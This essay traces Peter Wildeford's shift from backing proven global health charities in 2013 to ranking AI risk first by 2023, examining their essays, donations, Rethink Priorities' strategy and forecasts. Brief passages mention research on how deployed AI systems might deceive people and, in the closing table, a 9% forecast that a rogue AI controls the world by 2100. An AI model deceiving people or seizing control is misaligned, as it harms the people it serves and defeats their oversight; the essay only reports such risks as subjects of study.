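# Peter Wildeford's move from broad effective altruism to AI risk and policy

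## The 2013 case for proven charities over speculative causes

Peter Wildeford is a researcher and forecaster who works full time on US artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Until about 2020 they published as Peter Hurford. In 2013 Wildeford argued that donors should prefer proven global health charities to speculative work on human extinction. They later co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that covers global health, animal welfare and AI, and by 2023 they ranked AI risk above every other cause. Their essays, donations, forecasts and jobs over those years show how their priorities changed and let readers test the reasons they gave.

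Wildeford wrote for readers in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Much of the movement's debate concerns cause prioritization, the comparison of whole problem areas such as global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Members often compare causes by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By that measure, a one in a thousand chance of saving a million lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends a short list of charities after studying the evidence for their programmes. In 2013 its list included the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, GiveDirectly, which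 gives cash to poor households, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms.

### The August 2013 essay

Wildeford was living in Oxford, a centre of the movement, where some effective altruists thought existential risk deserved most of the money. Wildeford (2013) disagreed in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, though on narrower grounds than the title suggests. They accepted that the far future matters most, "by far", and that people can influence it, and doubted only that anyone can do so reliably.

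Wildeford's doubt extended beyond extinction to any cause that promised a very large payoff under high uncertainty. They called such causes speculative and included the reduction of animal suffering among them. They had already published a post against eating meat, so the doubt did not come from indifference to animals. Wildeford thought both causes lacked evidence that the work succeeds. Someone with these views could move to existential risk without changing their values if they came to believe that some particular work on it succeeds.

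Without such evidence, Wildeford wrote, donors fall back on common sense. They might reason that cultural exchanges between the United States and China should breed goodwill, which should make nuclear war less likely, so the exchanges must be worth funding. Similar reasoning supports donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expected AI systems to design better AI systems until one far surpassed humans. The argument was that this system would need to be benevolent, so donors should pay MIRI to write papers on the subject. To show how often plausible reasoning fails, Wildeford sent readers to a quiz by Benjamin Todd that asks people to guess which of eight social programmes worked. Few do well. The Even Start Family Literacy Program, for example, sounds like an obvious success but had no effect. One reader of *Why I'm skeptical about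 unproven causes* on the discussion site LessWrong asked whether Todd had sampled the eight programmes at random or picked them for their surprising results. If Todd picked surprises, the quiz is weak evidence about common sense in general.

GiveWell's own history is better evidence. GiveWell investigated a claim that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure blindness for $50 and found the number suspect. It also once estimated that VillageReach, then its top charity, saved a life for under $1,000, but after further investigation it was unsure whether the charity had any effect.

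The deworming case is the best documented. In 2006 an 18-author chapter in a major reference work on health in developing countries put the cost of a year of healthy life through deworming at $3.41. According to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, staff obtained the spreadsheet behind this estimate in 2011 and found five errors. The published severity weights for two symptoms of roundworm infection had been swapped, so a modest cognitive deficit was weighted at 0.463 instead of 0.024, on a scale where death is 1. Counting children at risk as already ill multiplied the number of cases by 20, and using the wrong population multiplied it by about 5 again. Correcting all five errors raised the cost to $326.43, about 96 times the published figure.

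Wildeford's account ends with that number, but GiveWell considered it too harsh on deworming. GiveWell's best estimate was $30 to $80, which makes the original estimate too optimistic by a factor of roughly 9 to 23. Staff still called deworming highly promising, and Wildeford still counted a deworming charity among the proven ones. The episode shows that a published estimate can be badly wrong, and that a cause can lose nine tenths of its apparent value and still be worth funding.

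The episode does support distrust of estimates that nobody can check. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* shows the deworming figure moving through $23.92, $256, $529 and $385 as staff apply one correction or another, then reaching $326, and falling to $138 once they count long-term effects properly. The errors had gone uncorrected for about five years, despite many citations. GiveWell explained that people in aid can use a wrong figure indefinitely because nothing visibly goes wrong. Errors are even harder to notice in work on events that may be centuries away. A selection effect also favours Wildeford's conclusion. The reference work had ranked this treatment second among all health interventions, and overestimates tend to collect at the top of any long ranking. Speculative causes likewise attract donors because they promise the largest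 payoffs.

Nick Beckstead, whose work on the far future Wildeford cites, had already argued in a 2011 reply to GiveWell that flaws in the deworming estimate were a poor reason to avoid estimates in areas that had none yet, such as existential risk. Even low-quality numbers, Beckstead wrote, could help with a first pass there. GiveWell agreed. Wildeford's evidence is therefore a reason to lower speculative estimates, perhaps by a lot, and the dispute is over whether the lowered estimates still exceed the estimate for bed nets.

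### Forecasts, feedback and bias

Estimates for existential risk also depend on predictions. Wildeford cited the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when the subject is stable, they get feedback and they can use objective analysis, but badly when they assess changing situations and human behaviour without those aids. Forecasts of how a donation will alter the far future have all the features that lead experts to judge badly. Wildeford concluded that donors should stay with interventions whose results they can predict, or pay for better prediction.

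A LessWrong commenter accepted Shanteau's finding but disputed how far it reaches. The commenter argued that expert opinion on when advanced AI will arrive is nearly worthless, but that claims about how such a system would behave are more solid and rest more on argument than on expertise. As a comparison, the commenter said that analysts failed to predict the iPhone, yet it still followed the ordinary economics of copying and competition. The reply has some force against a general dismissal of far-future reasoning. It has much less against Wildeford's actual doubt, because a donor can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing whether a certain group's papers will make it safer.

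Wildeford made a similar point against people who proposed broad improvements, such as better education or better incentives in science, as a hedge against not knowing which danger will come. He argued that a donor who wants to improve education still has to fund a particular organisation's programme, which is again a specific bet with no track record.

The psychological part of the essay is weaker. Wildeford conceded that several biases lead people to neglect speculative causes: ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown odds), the absurdity heuristic (dismissing what sounds strange), scope neglect (insensitivity to how many people a problem affects) and overconfidence. They countered with biases that favor such causes: optimism, an inflated sense of control, attraction to impressive claims, selective memory for attempts that worked, and the conjunction fallacy (overrating plans with many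 steps). A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, works only about 35% of the time.

That calculation is right, but someone who thinks a cause is a thousand times better than bed nets would still think it 350 times better after multiplying by 35%. Ten steps at 50% each, or about one chance in a thousand, would be needed to cancel the advantage. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities has also already avoided the fallacy.

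Readers also disputed the idea that existential risk benefits from a "wow factor", since the subject was fringe and almost unfunded while the Gates Foundation and the United Nations worked on poverty. Wildeford replied that the claim was about status inside effective altruism and LessWrong, and edited the essay to say so. One commenter noted that even there, GiveWell and the philosopher Peter Singer had large followings and had not publicly advocated work on existential risk. Wildeford expected the biases in favour of speculative work to outweigh those against it because such work lacks the feedback that would correct them. This is plausible, but it repeats the argument about feedback, and nobody in the exchange measured any of the biases.

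### The lottery with no stated odds

Wildeford then offered a thought experiment from decision theory. A ticket costs $2 and may win $100, but the seller does not state the odds. Wildeford found the ticket unappealing even if the buyer knows that the chance of winning is roughly between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10, and wrote that donors to speculative causes face the same bet.

These figures do not support refusing the $2 ticket, which breaks even at a 1 in 50 chance of winning $100. The buyer loses $1.33 on average if the chance is 1 in 150 and gains $8 if it is 1 in 10. If every chance in that range is equally likely, the average chance is (1/150 + 1/10) ÷ 2, or about 5.33%. The ticket is then worth about $5.33, for an expected gain of $3.33. Only a seventh of the range lies below the break-even point.

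An "even spread" can mean other things, however, and the answer moves with the meaning.

| Assumption about the odds | Average chance of winning | Expected gain on a $2 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Every chance from 1/150 to 1/10 is equally likely | 5.33% | $3.33 |
| Every doubling of the chance is equally likely | 3.45% | $1.45 |
| The chance is 1 in N, and every N from 10 to 150 is equally likely | 1.93% | –$0.07 |

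Under two of these assumptions the ticket is a good buy, and under the third it is roughly a fair one. A buyer would find it clearly unattractive only if they believed the true chance was near the bottom of the range or disliked unknown odds as such. Wildeford gave no reason in the example to believe the chance was that low, which leaves the dislike of unknown odds, known as ambiguity aversion. A few paragraphs earlier, Wildeford had listed it among the biases that make people take speculative causes less seriously than they should.

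Whether it is a bias is an old question. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, uses the standard example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn with ten red balls and twenty others that are black or white in an unknown mixture. A person averse to ambiguity would rather bet on red, which has a known one-in-three chance, than on black, although nothing suggests that black is rarer. In their published experiment, Binmore and colleagues (2012) found that people mostly treated the unknown possibilities as equally likely, and that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. Wildeford's reaction to the ticket may therefore be less common than the essay suggests, but the way most people bet doesn't establish whether they ought to bet that way.

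The philosopher Adam Elga's argument in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* bears on that second question and also applies to the lottery. Suppose someone also offers a $97 ticket that pays $100 if the first ticket loses. It is a good buy if the first ticket's chance of winning is below 3%. Someone who can only place that chance between 1/150 and 1/10 can't tell whether it is above 2%, or whether it is below 3%, and so may turn down both tickets. Together the tickets cost $99 and pay $100 whatever happens, so turning down both means giving up a certain $1 profit. Elga assumes that a rational person who knows both offers are coming must accept at least one. If he is right, a range of odds that includes break-even is not a good enough reason to refuse a bet.

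Readers on LessWrong suggested that the intuition arises because a lottery seller sets the rules and profits when the buyer loses, so the seller's failure to disclose the odds is a bad sign. One commenter preferred a comparison with shares in a startup that makes an unfamiliar product, where the odds are just as unclear but nobody designed the investment to fail.

A better defence of Wildeford's caution relies on pessimism about speculative estimates rather than on the aversion. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent merely because they give the same expected value. Wildeford argued similarly in a second essay, *What would it take to prove a speculative cause*, which proposed starting with a sceptical estimate, closer to the figure for an average charity than to the advocates' figure, and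 revising it as evidence comes in. On that approach, a donor turns down a speculative cause because earlier causes with similar promises achieved much less than people had claimed. This reasoning is sound, and it rests on GiveWell's record of failed estimates, so it doesn't need the lottery analogy.

Some advocates of speculative causes said these causes would still be the better choice even if their estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Wildeford answered with Nate Silver's account of the 2008 mortgage crisis. The rating agency Moody's had raised its default estimates by 50% to be safe, but defaults were about 200 times what the agencies had claimed. Silver calculated that the estimated risk could differ by a factor of 160,000 depending on whether defaults were independent or moved together.

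This shows that a thousandfold margin can be too small, but the example fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. The agencies underestimated the risk of a catastrophe, which is hardly a reason to spend less on preventing them. They also wrongly assumed independence, as Wildeford did in his ten-step calculation. If those steps succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 90% rather than 35%.

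The discount for unreliable estimates and the point about feedback still hold despite these objections, but Wildeford's own premise creates a difficulty. If the far future matters most, then the value of a bed net also depends mainly on its far-future effects, which nobody has measured either. A LessWrong commenter thought that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, had made a stronger case for their effect on the far future than anyone had made for malaria nets. Wildeford admitted that the long-term impact of a GiveWell charity was unclear and relied on its near-term benefit. That is reasonable if far-future effects are too obscure to guide the choice either way, but harder to defend if someone can predict a few of them slightly better than chance.

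### Spending in order to learn

Wildeford's case against speculative causes exempted money spent on finding out which causes work, because the information is valuable even if a cause turns out badly. They recommended exploring first, to learn more about where money does good, and then exploiting what one has learned. In August 2013 they thought real chances to explore were rare, because many promising organisations measured their results too poorly for a donor to learn anything, and others already had all the money they needed. Wildeford therefore planned to resume giving to GiveWell's top charities, except where they could learn something from a donation. They said they were open to the idea that speculative causes have high impact and looked forward to funding them once they were better proven.

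When readers asked what would count as proof, Wildeford described a sliding scale in *What would it take to prove a speculative cause*. Bed nets were near the top, with 23 randomised trials, which Wildeford called a very high bar. For leaflets and advertisements against factory farming, the available estimates ranged from $0.02 to $65.92 per year of animal suffering averted. Wildeford said they would start donating if about three more independent studies, with control groups and longer follow-up, still showed that at least 1% of people changed their diet. MIRI was harder to test because the problem it worked on was so far in the future, but it could seek reviews from independent AI experts and check whether it was influencing other researchers.

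Wildeford soon abandoned the search for a threshold. In *Follow up to Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes*, probably written before the end of the year, they called the idea of a fixed standard of proof mistaken and endorsed expected value calculations, provided that people stay sceptical of themselves and keep measuring. They no longer thought it important to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which already attracted a good deal of money, and wanted all of their donations to go toward assessing impact. They also now thought that organisations generate more information through ordinary work than they had assumed, which made it more worthwhile to fund speculative causes simply to keep them running. In what is evidently their own reply under the same essay, also titled *Where I've changed my mind on my approach*, Wildeford added that they did not insist on randomised trials, and that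 well-understood work on existential risk might exist but they did not yet know what it was.

In *Where I'm giving and why*, published on 24 December, Wildeford (2013), still a college student, decided to set aside 20% of their income, give very little of it for the time being and keep the rest invested. They found GiveWell's recommendations poorer than usual that year. They also judged that GiveWell itself could not make good use of more funding because the foundation Good Ventures now supported it. They asked for donations to GiveDirectly as birthday and Christmas gifts but gave it none of their own money.

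Wildeford was also watching five organisations that seemed to be learning in useful ways, and could imagine moving significant sums to them: the Centre for Effective Altruism, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Effective Animal Activism and the Foundational Research Institute, which had yet to launch. Wildeford liked MIRI's commitment to "lean non-profit" methods but worried that theoretical work can continue for years without teaching anyone anything. They did not yet know enough about how any of the five checked its own progress to give it a large donation.

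## Giving and research across several causes, 2014 to 2022

### The December 2017 donations

Four years after the sceptical essay, Wildeford was earning to give, which means doing paid work to donate from the salary. In *Four Organizations EAs Should Fully Fund for 2018*, Wildeford (2017) announced gifts totalling $42,500, none of them for AI. Charity Science Health received $25,000, Rethink Charity $12,500, and Wild-Animal Suffering Research and the Sentience Institute $2,500 each.

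Wildeford chose organisations that met three criteria. Each was clearly limited mainly by money and had a plan for using more. Each ran a real risk of missing its fundraising target. And each looked better than the average use of money in effective altruism. Wildeford accepted that other organisations might achieve more per dollar, but expected them to raise the money anyway, so that one more donation would change little. The Open Philanthropy Project, a very large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, by then funded much of the movement, so Wildeford looked for groups that its staff might not find, might consider too small, or might reject for reasons Wildeford disagreed with.

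Charity Science Health texted new mothers to remind them when to have their babies vaccinated. Existing evidence suggested that reminders raise vaccination rates by 8.7 to 17.5 percentage points, and Wildeford thought the programme might be twice as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity still needed $495,000 for a randomised trial of its own programme. If the trial succeeded, the charity could move millions of dollars to a better intervention than donors already had, and if it failed, its talented team could try something else.

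Rethink Charity ran three projects. One taught high school students about effective altruism, another supported local groups, and RC Forward let Canadians make tax-deductible gifts to recommended charities abroad. Wildeford considered RC Forward the safe part of the grant, since an earlier version had moved over $500,000 in a year, but saw a substantial risk that the other two would not be cost-effective. Wildeford trusted the staff to notice failure and learn from it. A commenter asked what failure would look like. Finding one student who became a leading AI safety researcher would be informative but very unlikely, and moderate changes in students' donations would be weak evidence either way. The objection is a good one, because collecting data helps only if some result would lead the staff to stop.

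The two animal grants went to research. Wildeford was not convinced that wild animals generally have bad lives, or that all of them matter enough morally for their welfare to compete with other causes, but thought the work could be "wildly cost-effective". Wildeford read all of the output of Wild-Animal Suffering Research and checked whether random citations supported the claims made. The group had looked into euthanasia for elderly elephants and found it unpromising. The Sentience Institute studied how social change happens, with case studies on nuclear power and the British anti-slavery movement. Wildeford believed that a lack of basic research on which interventions deserve priority was holding back progress in animal welfare, but was less keen on the institute's possible move into public outreach.

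The grants look like a small change of mind from 2013, when Wildeford called animal work speculative. The trial, the two research groups and most of Rethink Charity's work fit the exception Wildeford had already made for spending in order to learn, and the two animal groups received only 12% of the money.

The selection had weaknesses, some of which Wildeford disclosed. Wildeford was a board member of Charity Science Health and had close friends there and at Rethink Charity, and the two organisations received 88% of the total. When a commenter asked for numerical comparisons, Wildeford had an older estimate of the value of creating a new top charity and a rough guess for research into priorities, but nothing for Rethink Charity. Wildeford had aimed to find organisations that were good enough and doubted that such figures would help.

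Later events also weakened the case for the animal grants. The research may have been as good as Wildeford thought, but it came to depend less on small donors. EA Funds, which pools donations for expert managers to distribute, had already given money to both animal groups in November. Wildeford learned of this after choosing them and wrote that donors could not count on the fund to fill any more of the groups' funding gaps. By March 2018 the fund's manager, Lewis Bollard, was recommending another $100,000 for Wild-Animal Suffering Research and $70,000 for the Sentience Institute, about 62% and 38% of what the groups had been trying to raise.

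### Why AI received nothing

Wildeford said they left out existential risk because they were "very uninformed" about the organisations working on it and had the impression that Open Philanthropy had already filled most of the funding gaps. Carl Shulman, who did some work for Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, disputed that impression in the comments on Wildeford's post.

Shulman pointed out that Open Philanthropy often preferred to supply no more than half of a grantee's budget, so that the organisation would not depend on one donor. This leaves a gap for others and can work like a delayed matching grant, since each dollar from a small donor allows Open Philanthropy to add another without exceeding its half. Open Philanthropy could have spent that second dollar elsewhere, but the effect could offset much of the decline in the value of each additional dollar as a budget grows.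 Shulman added that this decline is usually gradual, because an organisation with enough money for its main plan can still build reserves or consider expanding.

Shulman estimated that small donors could top up many of Open Philanthropy's AI grants and achieve a quarter to a half as much per dollar as the grant did on average. On that estimate, crowding out is a decisive objection to such donations only if the average AI grant is less than two to four times as good as the alternatives. Wildeford had not compared the average AI grant with the alternatives.

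Shulman suggested a donor lottery for grants that are too much trouble to arrange for a small sum. Participants pool their money, and one of them is drawn to decide where all of it goes, with a probability proportional to their contribution. Someone who puts in $2,500 for a 1 in 40 chance of directing $100,000 still directs $2,500 on average, but has to do the research only if they win.

Of Wildeford's choices, Shulman thought Charity Science Health looked attractive for someone who would otherwise fund bed nets, and the animal groups for someone who would otherwise fund an established animal charity. Shulman also thought that Open Philanthropy's growth had made new projects more valuable to create, since Open Philanthropy might later support them, and that this counted in favour of several of the four. But Shulman thought the best opportunities for an extra dollar were in reducing existential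 risk.

Wildeford thanked Shulman and largely dropped the argument about crowding out. They now said the main obstacle was that they didn't know enough about AI to recommend anything in it. They had thought about learning more, but said it would take a lot of time and they had not made it a priority.

Another commenter called this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. The commenter asked why Wildeford didn't study AI or enter a donor lottery if AI was plausibly the better cause. Wildeford replied with what they called "excuses", in order of importance. The first was that AI might be better than global poverty or animal welfare, but not so plausibly better that its expected value dwarfed that of the four organisations. They were also "basically okay" with the streetlight effect, because many donors were working together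 and each needed only to do better than average. They added that almost nobody had explored every cause thoroughly, so almost anyone could be criticised for the same thing. Finally, they were keeping some savings against financial uncertainty and could donate more once they had learned more.

The appeal to a division of labour is partly reasonable, since other donors did cover AI. Michael Dickens collected the choices of several dozen people in *Where Some People Donated in 2017*. The blogger Zvi gave to MIRI and called AI safety "the most important, urgent and under-funded cause", and Ben Henry reviewed a range of AI safety organisations before donating. But donors who divide the labour still need a way to decide which part to take. None of Wildeford's answers addressed the lottery, which would have spared them most of the effort of learning.

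A third commenter, who worked on reducing existential risk, tried to make "plausibly better" more exact. The commenter asked whether Wildeford, given six months to study AI, would expect to find better uses for extra money there than in global poverty and animal welfare. If the answer was "plausibly so, but probably not", the commenter could understand the donations, because nobody can investigate everything. If it was "probably, yes", the commenter thought Wildeford should present the recommendations as conditional on already favouring global poverty or animals, and should consider following someone with good judgement about AI. Wildeford said the first answer "captures my views best right now".

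Wildeford made that forecast while admitting to knowing little about the field, and it leaves open whether six months of study would have been worthwhile. If study had, say, a 20% chance of finding something five times as good as the four organisations and otherwise changed nothing, it would raise the expected value of the donations by 80%, equivalent to giving another $34,000. Half a year of skilled work could easily cost that much, so the decision not to study AI was defensible for a donor of this size. The same odds would make study an obvious choice for anyone about to direct millions of dollars or a research organisation.

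### Rethink Priorities and the turn from nuclear risk to AI

Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities with Marcus A. Davis in 2018. Its research later extended to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Wildeford later gave several reasons for covering so many causes. Nobody could be sure which was best, and extra work in any one would bring diminishing returns. Many donations came with restrictions, so dropping one cause would not free its money for another. The departments could share resources, and breadth kept options open if the evidence changed. Wildeford also admitted that the available funding influenced the organisation's priorities. Its range of work is therefore a poor guide to what Wildeford personally believed, since even a leader certain that AI mattered most would have had reason to keep an animal department that donors were willing to pay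 for.

The organisation's first work on catastrophic risk was about nuclear weapons, Wildeford said in *Peter Wildeford on Forecasting*, a spring 2022 interview with The Inside View. Luisa Rodriguez led the research and published several articles. Michael Aird then spent about another year on it and built a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that split nuclear risk into questions the public could forecast. The organisation then made what Wildeford called a strategy decision to move the team to AI governance, and left much of the nuclear work unfinished. Aird published some of the drafts as rough notes in his own time.

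By the time of the interview, Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni were running the AI team. Its projects included a survey of intermediate goals that funders might pursue, such as more skilled immigration to the United States, and studies of how a whistleblowing system for AI might work and how deployed systems might deceive people. Wildeford said the team studied the long-term effects of transformative AI, including artificial general intelligence, and worked on nearer problems such as deepfakes only where that work helped with the larger ones.

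Wildeford did not say in the interview why AI had displaced nuclear weapons. They thought nuclear danger was lower than in the 1980s, when total stockpiles were six times larger and the world had forty fewer years of experience of avoiding nuclear war. But they also thought it was higher than five years earlier, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine, so a fall in nuclear risk can't be the whole explanation. A likelier one is the influence of *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued that AI could transform the world within the century. Wildeford said in the interview that they found the series "very personally persuasive".

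Wildeford had also become a practised forecaster. In December 2021 they put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 55% to 60%. When asked about a nuclear strike on London, they started with a 5% chance of war between Russia and NATO, a 40% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, and a 60% chance that London would then be a target. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, which Wildeford thought was too high. They preferred a third or a fifth of 1%, before adding the risk of accidental war.

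The correction was four- to sixfold and came from judgement alone. In 2013, Wildeford had worried about a lack of feedback. Forecasts about the war in Ukraine do provide it, because their results arrive within weeks or months and can train a person's judgement. An AI catastrophe offers no comparable series of results to learn from, so success at forecasting events like the war is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

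### Large budgets and the case for spending soon

More money had also become available. In 2017 Wildeford had been looking for small groups that might miss their targets. By 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency fortune, was planning to give away between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and Wildeford thought Open Philanthropy could donate several hundred million more. Wildeford believed that the movement's wealth was growing faster than anyone could spend it well, and that capable people were the scarce resource. Rethink Priorities set up a second longtermist team under Linch Zhang to find and help start projects that could absorb large sums.

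On 3 March 2022 Wildeford published a post called *In current EA, scalability matters*. In the interview, they summarised its argument that investigating a small project takes about as much effort as investigating a large one, so if money would otherwise sit idle, a less cost-effective project that can use far more of it may be the better find. For example, a project that does ten units of good per dollar but can spend only $1 million produces 10 million units, while one that does eight units per dollar and can spend $100 million produces 800 million. The argument fails if the idle money has a good use later, and it became much weaker in November 2022, when the collapse of the FTX exchange ended the Future Fund.

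The interviewer raised the first of those problems by mentioning Philip Trammell's research on patient philanthropy, which considers when donors should invest and give later. Wildeford gave two reasons for spending now. First, he found the chance of transformative change this century, above all from AI, "very hard to dismiss", and thought people should reduce the danger while they still could. Second, even if the decisive period came later, the world would need experienced researchers and grantmakers by then.

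The interviewer replied that training people for later is also a form of investment, so a patient donor could agree with the second reason. Wildeford accepted this and said they had not spent much time on Trammell's work. The case for urgency therefore rests mainly on the first reason, the belief that AI might soon change the world. Wildeford still wanted projects to meet a minimum standard and suggested eight times the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, the cash charity from GiveWell's 2013 list, which remained the benchmark.

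The growth of funding for AI also makes motives harder to separate. Wildeford described Rethink Priorities as an adviser to philanthropists, and its AI team worked for "stakeholders" who wanted research to inform their grants. Those funders had money for longtermist work while Wildeford was coming to find the case for it persuasive. Either the funding or his change of view could have led the organisation toward AI, and the interview does not show how much each contributed.

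### Survival, lock-in and digital minds

In June 2022 Wildeford turned to government policy with the post *Human survival is a policy choice*. Its title adapts "progress is a policy choice", a slogan from Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, the founders of the Institute for Progress. Wildeford agreed with them but added that people also have to survive, and that society did not seem very interested in choosing to. The post opens with pandemic preparedness in the United States, where the government seemed ready to repeat its earlier mistakes. The 2013 essay had asked which charity a donor could trust to reduce such dangers. Public policy is another way to reduce them, but it involves much larger sums, and the effect of any one donor or researcher is even harder to measure.

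On 1 September, Wildeford (2022) gave a fuller picture of their views on AI in *21 criticisms of EA I'm thinking about*. They wrote the list in a hurry for a contest and chose points for novelty, not importance, so it does not rank causes. They wrote that transformative AI was "potentially less than 20 years away". Their tentative best guess was that an existential catastrophe would more probably be lock-in, in which a bad state of the world becomes permanent, than human extinction. Some such states could involve enough suffering to be much worse than extinction, and Wildeford thought the movement put far too little effort into preventing these.

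Animals remained part of the argument. Wildeford warned that if researchers made AI follow human values, the resulting future might seem fine to most people but continue the harm that humans already do to other species. Wildeford wanted work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to take animals into account.

They were also worried about digital minds. Wildeford did not think any AI system of the time was conscious, but thought a conscious one might arrive even before transformative AI. They reasoned that bees are probably conscious and that computers already had enough power to match a bee on some tasks. This is weak support for the timing, because a computer as powerful as a bee's brain need not be conscious. Wildeford acknowledged how little anyone knows about the subject and concluded, more modestly, that people were not prepared for what might follow if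 computers could easily create billions of minds.

Wildeford also described how causes can work against each other. Economic development may increase factory farming, while reforms that help animals may raise food prices for the poor. Some efforts to promote science or reduce the risk of great-power war may conflict with preventing a race to build AI. These conflicts count against treating support for several causes as a simple hedge.

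Wildeford also still supported ordinary donations. In the same list, they complained that the movement had stopped encouraging people to earn to give. They wrote that someone in Chicago who works full time on the minimum wage and donates a tenth of their income can expect to save more than one life every two years.

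## The 2023 decision to put AI risk first

In July 2023 Wildeford took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Wildeford (2023), in *AMA*, wrote that Rethink Priorities had decided that year to move nearly all its longtermist work into AI because they and their colleagues judged the risk "unusually large and urgent", even beside other existential risks. They planned to revisit the decision in later years and did not want everyone else to abandon the other risks. Even so, the shift displaced other work. Rethink Priorities had worked on refuges that might survive a global catastrophe and on ultraviolet light that disinfects air, but by July it had no current work on how civilisation could withstand disasters.

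The decision covered only part of the organisation. Davis ran global health, animal welfare and a new Worldview Investigations Team, which studies how to compare causes. Wildeford ran AI governance, surveys (by then mostly about AI policy) and a team that helped start new organisations. According to Rethink Priorities' *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (2023), the governance staff had turned to short, fast reports and briefings on four subjects: computing power, China, the AI laboratories and US regulation. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* describes a search through hundreds of project ideas for ones that deserved a founding team, focusing on the laboratories and US policy. Wildeford hoped to raise about $900,000 for the incubation team to start organisations in 2024, compared with about $150,000 for similar work in animal welfare.

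### Why AI, and why then

In 2013, Wildeford already accepted that the far future matters most and doubted only that anyone could reliably improve it. The size and urgency of AI risk would not have resolved that doubt, but two other reasons from 2023 bear on it. In a strategy for April to October, Rethink Priorities (2023) cited an apparent increase in the tractability of some AI projects, meaning how much progress extra work can produce. Wildeford added in July that AI had been "rapidly mainstreaming" and that many more people were open to advice on it. However, the same attention had drawn in many more researchers, and Wildeford found it harder to keep up and to contribute anything new. A more receptive audience also makes it more likely that somebody will act on a report, but not that the report's advice is right.

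Wildeford also thought AI risk work had become "surprisingly underfunded", though a year earlier money had seemed to them more plentiful than good projects. Wildeford had an interest in saying so, since they were raising money for their own department, but others also saw a need for more funding. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, knew four AI safety research organisations, including Rethink Priorities, and reported that all four believed they could make more good hires with more money.

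The funding shortage helps answer a question left open from 2022, whether Rethink Priorities moved toward AI because money was available. By Wildeford's account, far more money was available for the best global health work than for animals or existential risk, and the FTX Future Fund no longer existed. An organisation that simply chased funding would have had less reason to go further into AI in 2023 than the year before. But Wildeford still worried in July that donors would steer the organisation, and did not say how much of the AI budget came from restricted grants.

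Sebastian Schmidt, a reader, remarked that none of Wildeford's reasons for working on several causes at once concerned scale or urgency, although Rethink Priorities had just relied on both to concentrate its longtermist work on AI. Donors' restrictions partly answer this objection, but they don't apply to unrestricted money, which Wildeford was trying hard to raise, or to leaders' time.

### Four donations of $1,000

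A reader asked which organisation, other than Rethink Priorities, it was morally best to fund. Wildeford ranked four and gave each $1,000 to back the advice with their own money:

1. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which they thought exceptionally well placed to influence British AI policy before that year's AI summit in the UK.
2. The Future Society, which worked on the European Union's AI Act and which they considered underrated by other people in AI governance.
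3. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which they said might do the best work of any AI policy organisation, their own included. It came third because they doubted the size of its funding gap and its plans for extra money.
4. The Humane League, an animal charity, as an "honorable mention".

In 2017 Wildeford had said they knew too little about AI to recommend anything in it. By 2023 they knew enough to rank three policy groups, though they still knew "very little" about technical alignment work and warned that something there might be better. They still asked what an extra dollar would do, so the group whose work they admired most came third. Their standard of evidence had changed more. In 2013 Wildeford wanted about three more controlled studies before giving to leaflets against factory farming. For the AI groups they cited good positions, good connections and competent work, and said that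 much of their information was confidential, so readers could not check it.

They called the list off-the-cuff and their views on donations "unusually in flux". They added that political candidates might be a better use of money than some of the four, but that US charity law barred them from soliciting such donations. The results of campaign donations have been measured even less than those of think tanks, so the remark is another sign of how far Wildeford had moved from the charities on GiveWell's list.

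Wildeford considered AI more pressing but still cared "a lot" about animals, and gave a quarter of the $4,000 to The Humane League. Wildeford doubted that the shrimp and insect projects then open to donors were better than The Humane League's work, though research at Rethink Priorities had persuaded some people otherwise.

Wildeford had written about this wider loyalty in March, in a personal essay they described as emotional rather than persuasive. The movement had just been through five rough months, and some members wanted to drop its name and promote causes such as AI risk separately. Wildeford was open to other names but wanted to protect three ideas they rarely found elsewhere. The first was radical empathy, or moral concern for beings most people ignore, including invertebrates and possible digital minds. The second was scope sensitivity, the willingness to help 100 people instead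 of 10 even when helping the 10 feels as good. The third was the scout mindset, which means looking for the truth instead of defending a side.

Wildeford feared that a campaign about AI risk alone would recruit people who lacked these habits. Those recruits might build the kind of AI Wildeford had warned of in 2022, which serves humans well but continues to harm animals. Such AI might also allow the abuse of huge numbers of digital minds. Wildeford thought effective altruism had already produced many AI developers who avoid meat and called this a big and unexpected win, but gave no numbers. They intended to stay with effective altruism "at least as an internal motivation", so taking a later job in AI policy without mentioning the movement would not by itself show that they had abandoned its ideas.

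### The forecasts of July 2023

Greg Colbourn, a reader who thought AI would probably end in disaster, asked Wildeford for his timelines and his estimate of the danger. Wildeford gave these probabilities for the end of 2100 and called them very tentative.

| The world at the end of 2100 (July 2023 view) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly familiar, with no explosive economic growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
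| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
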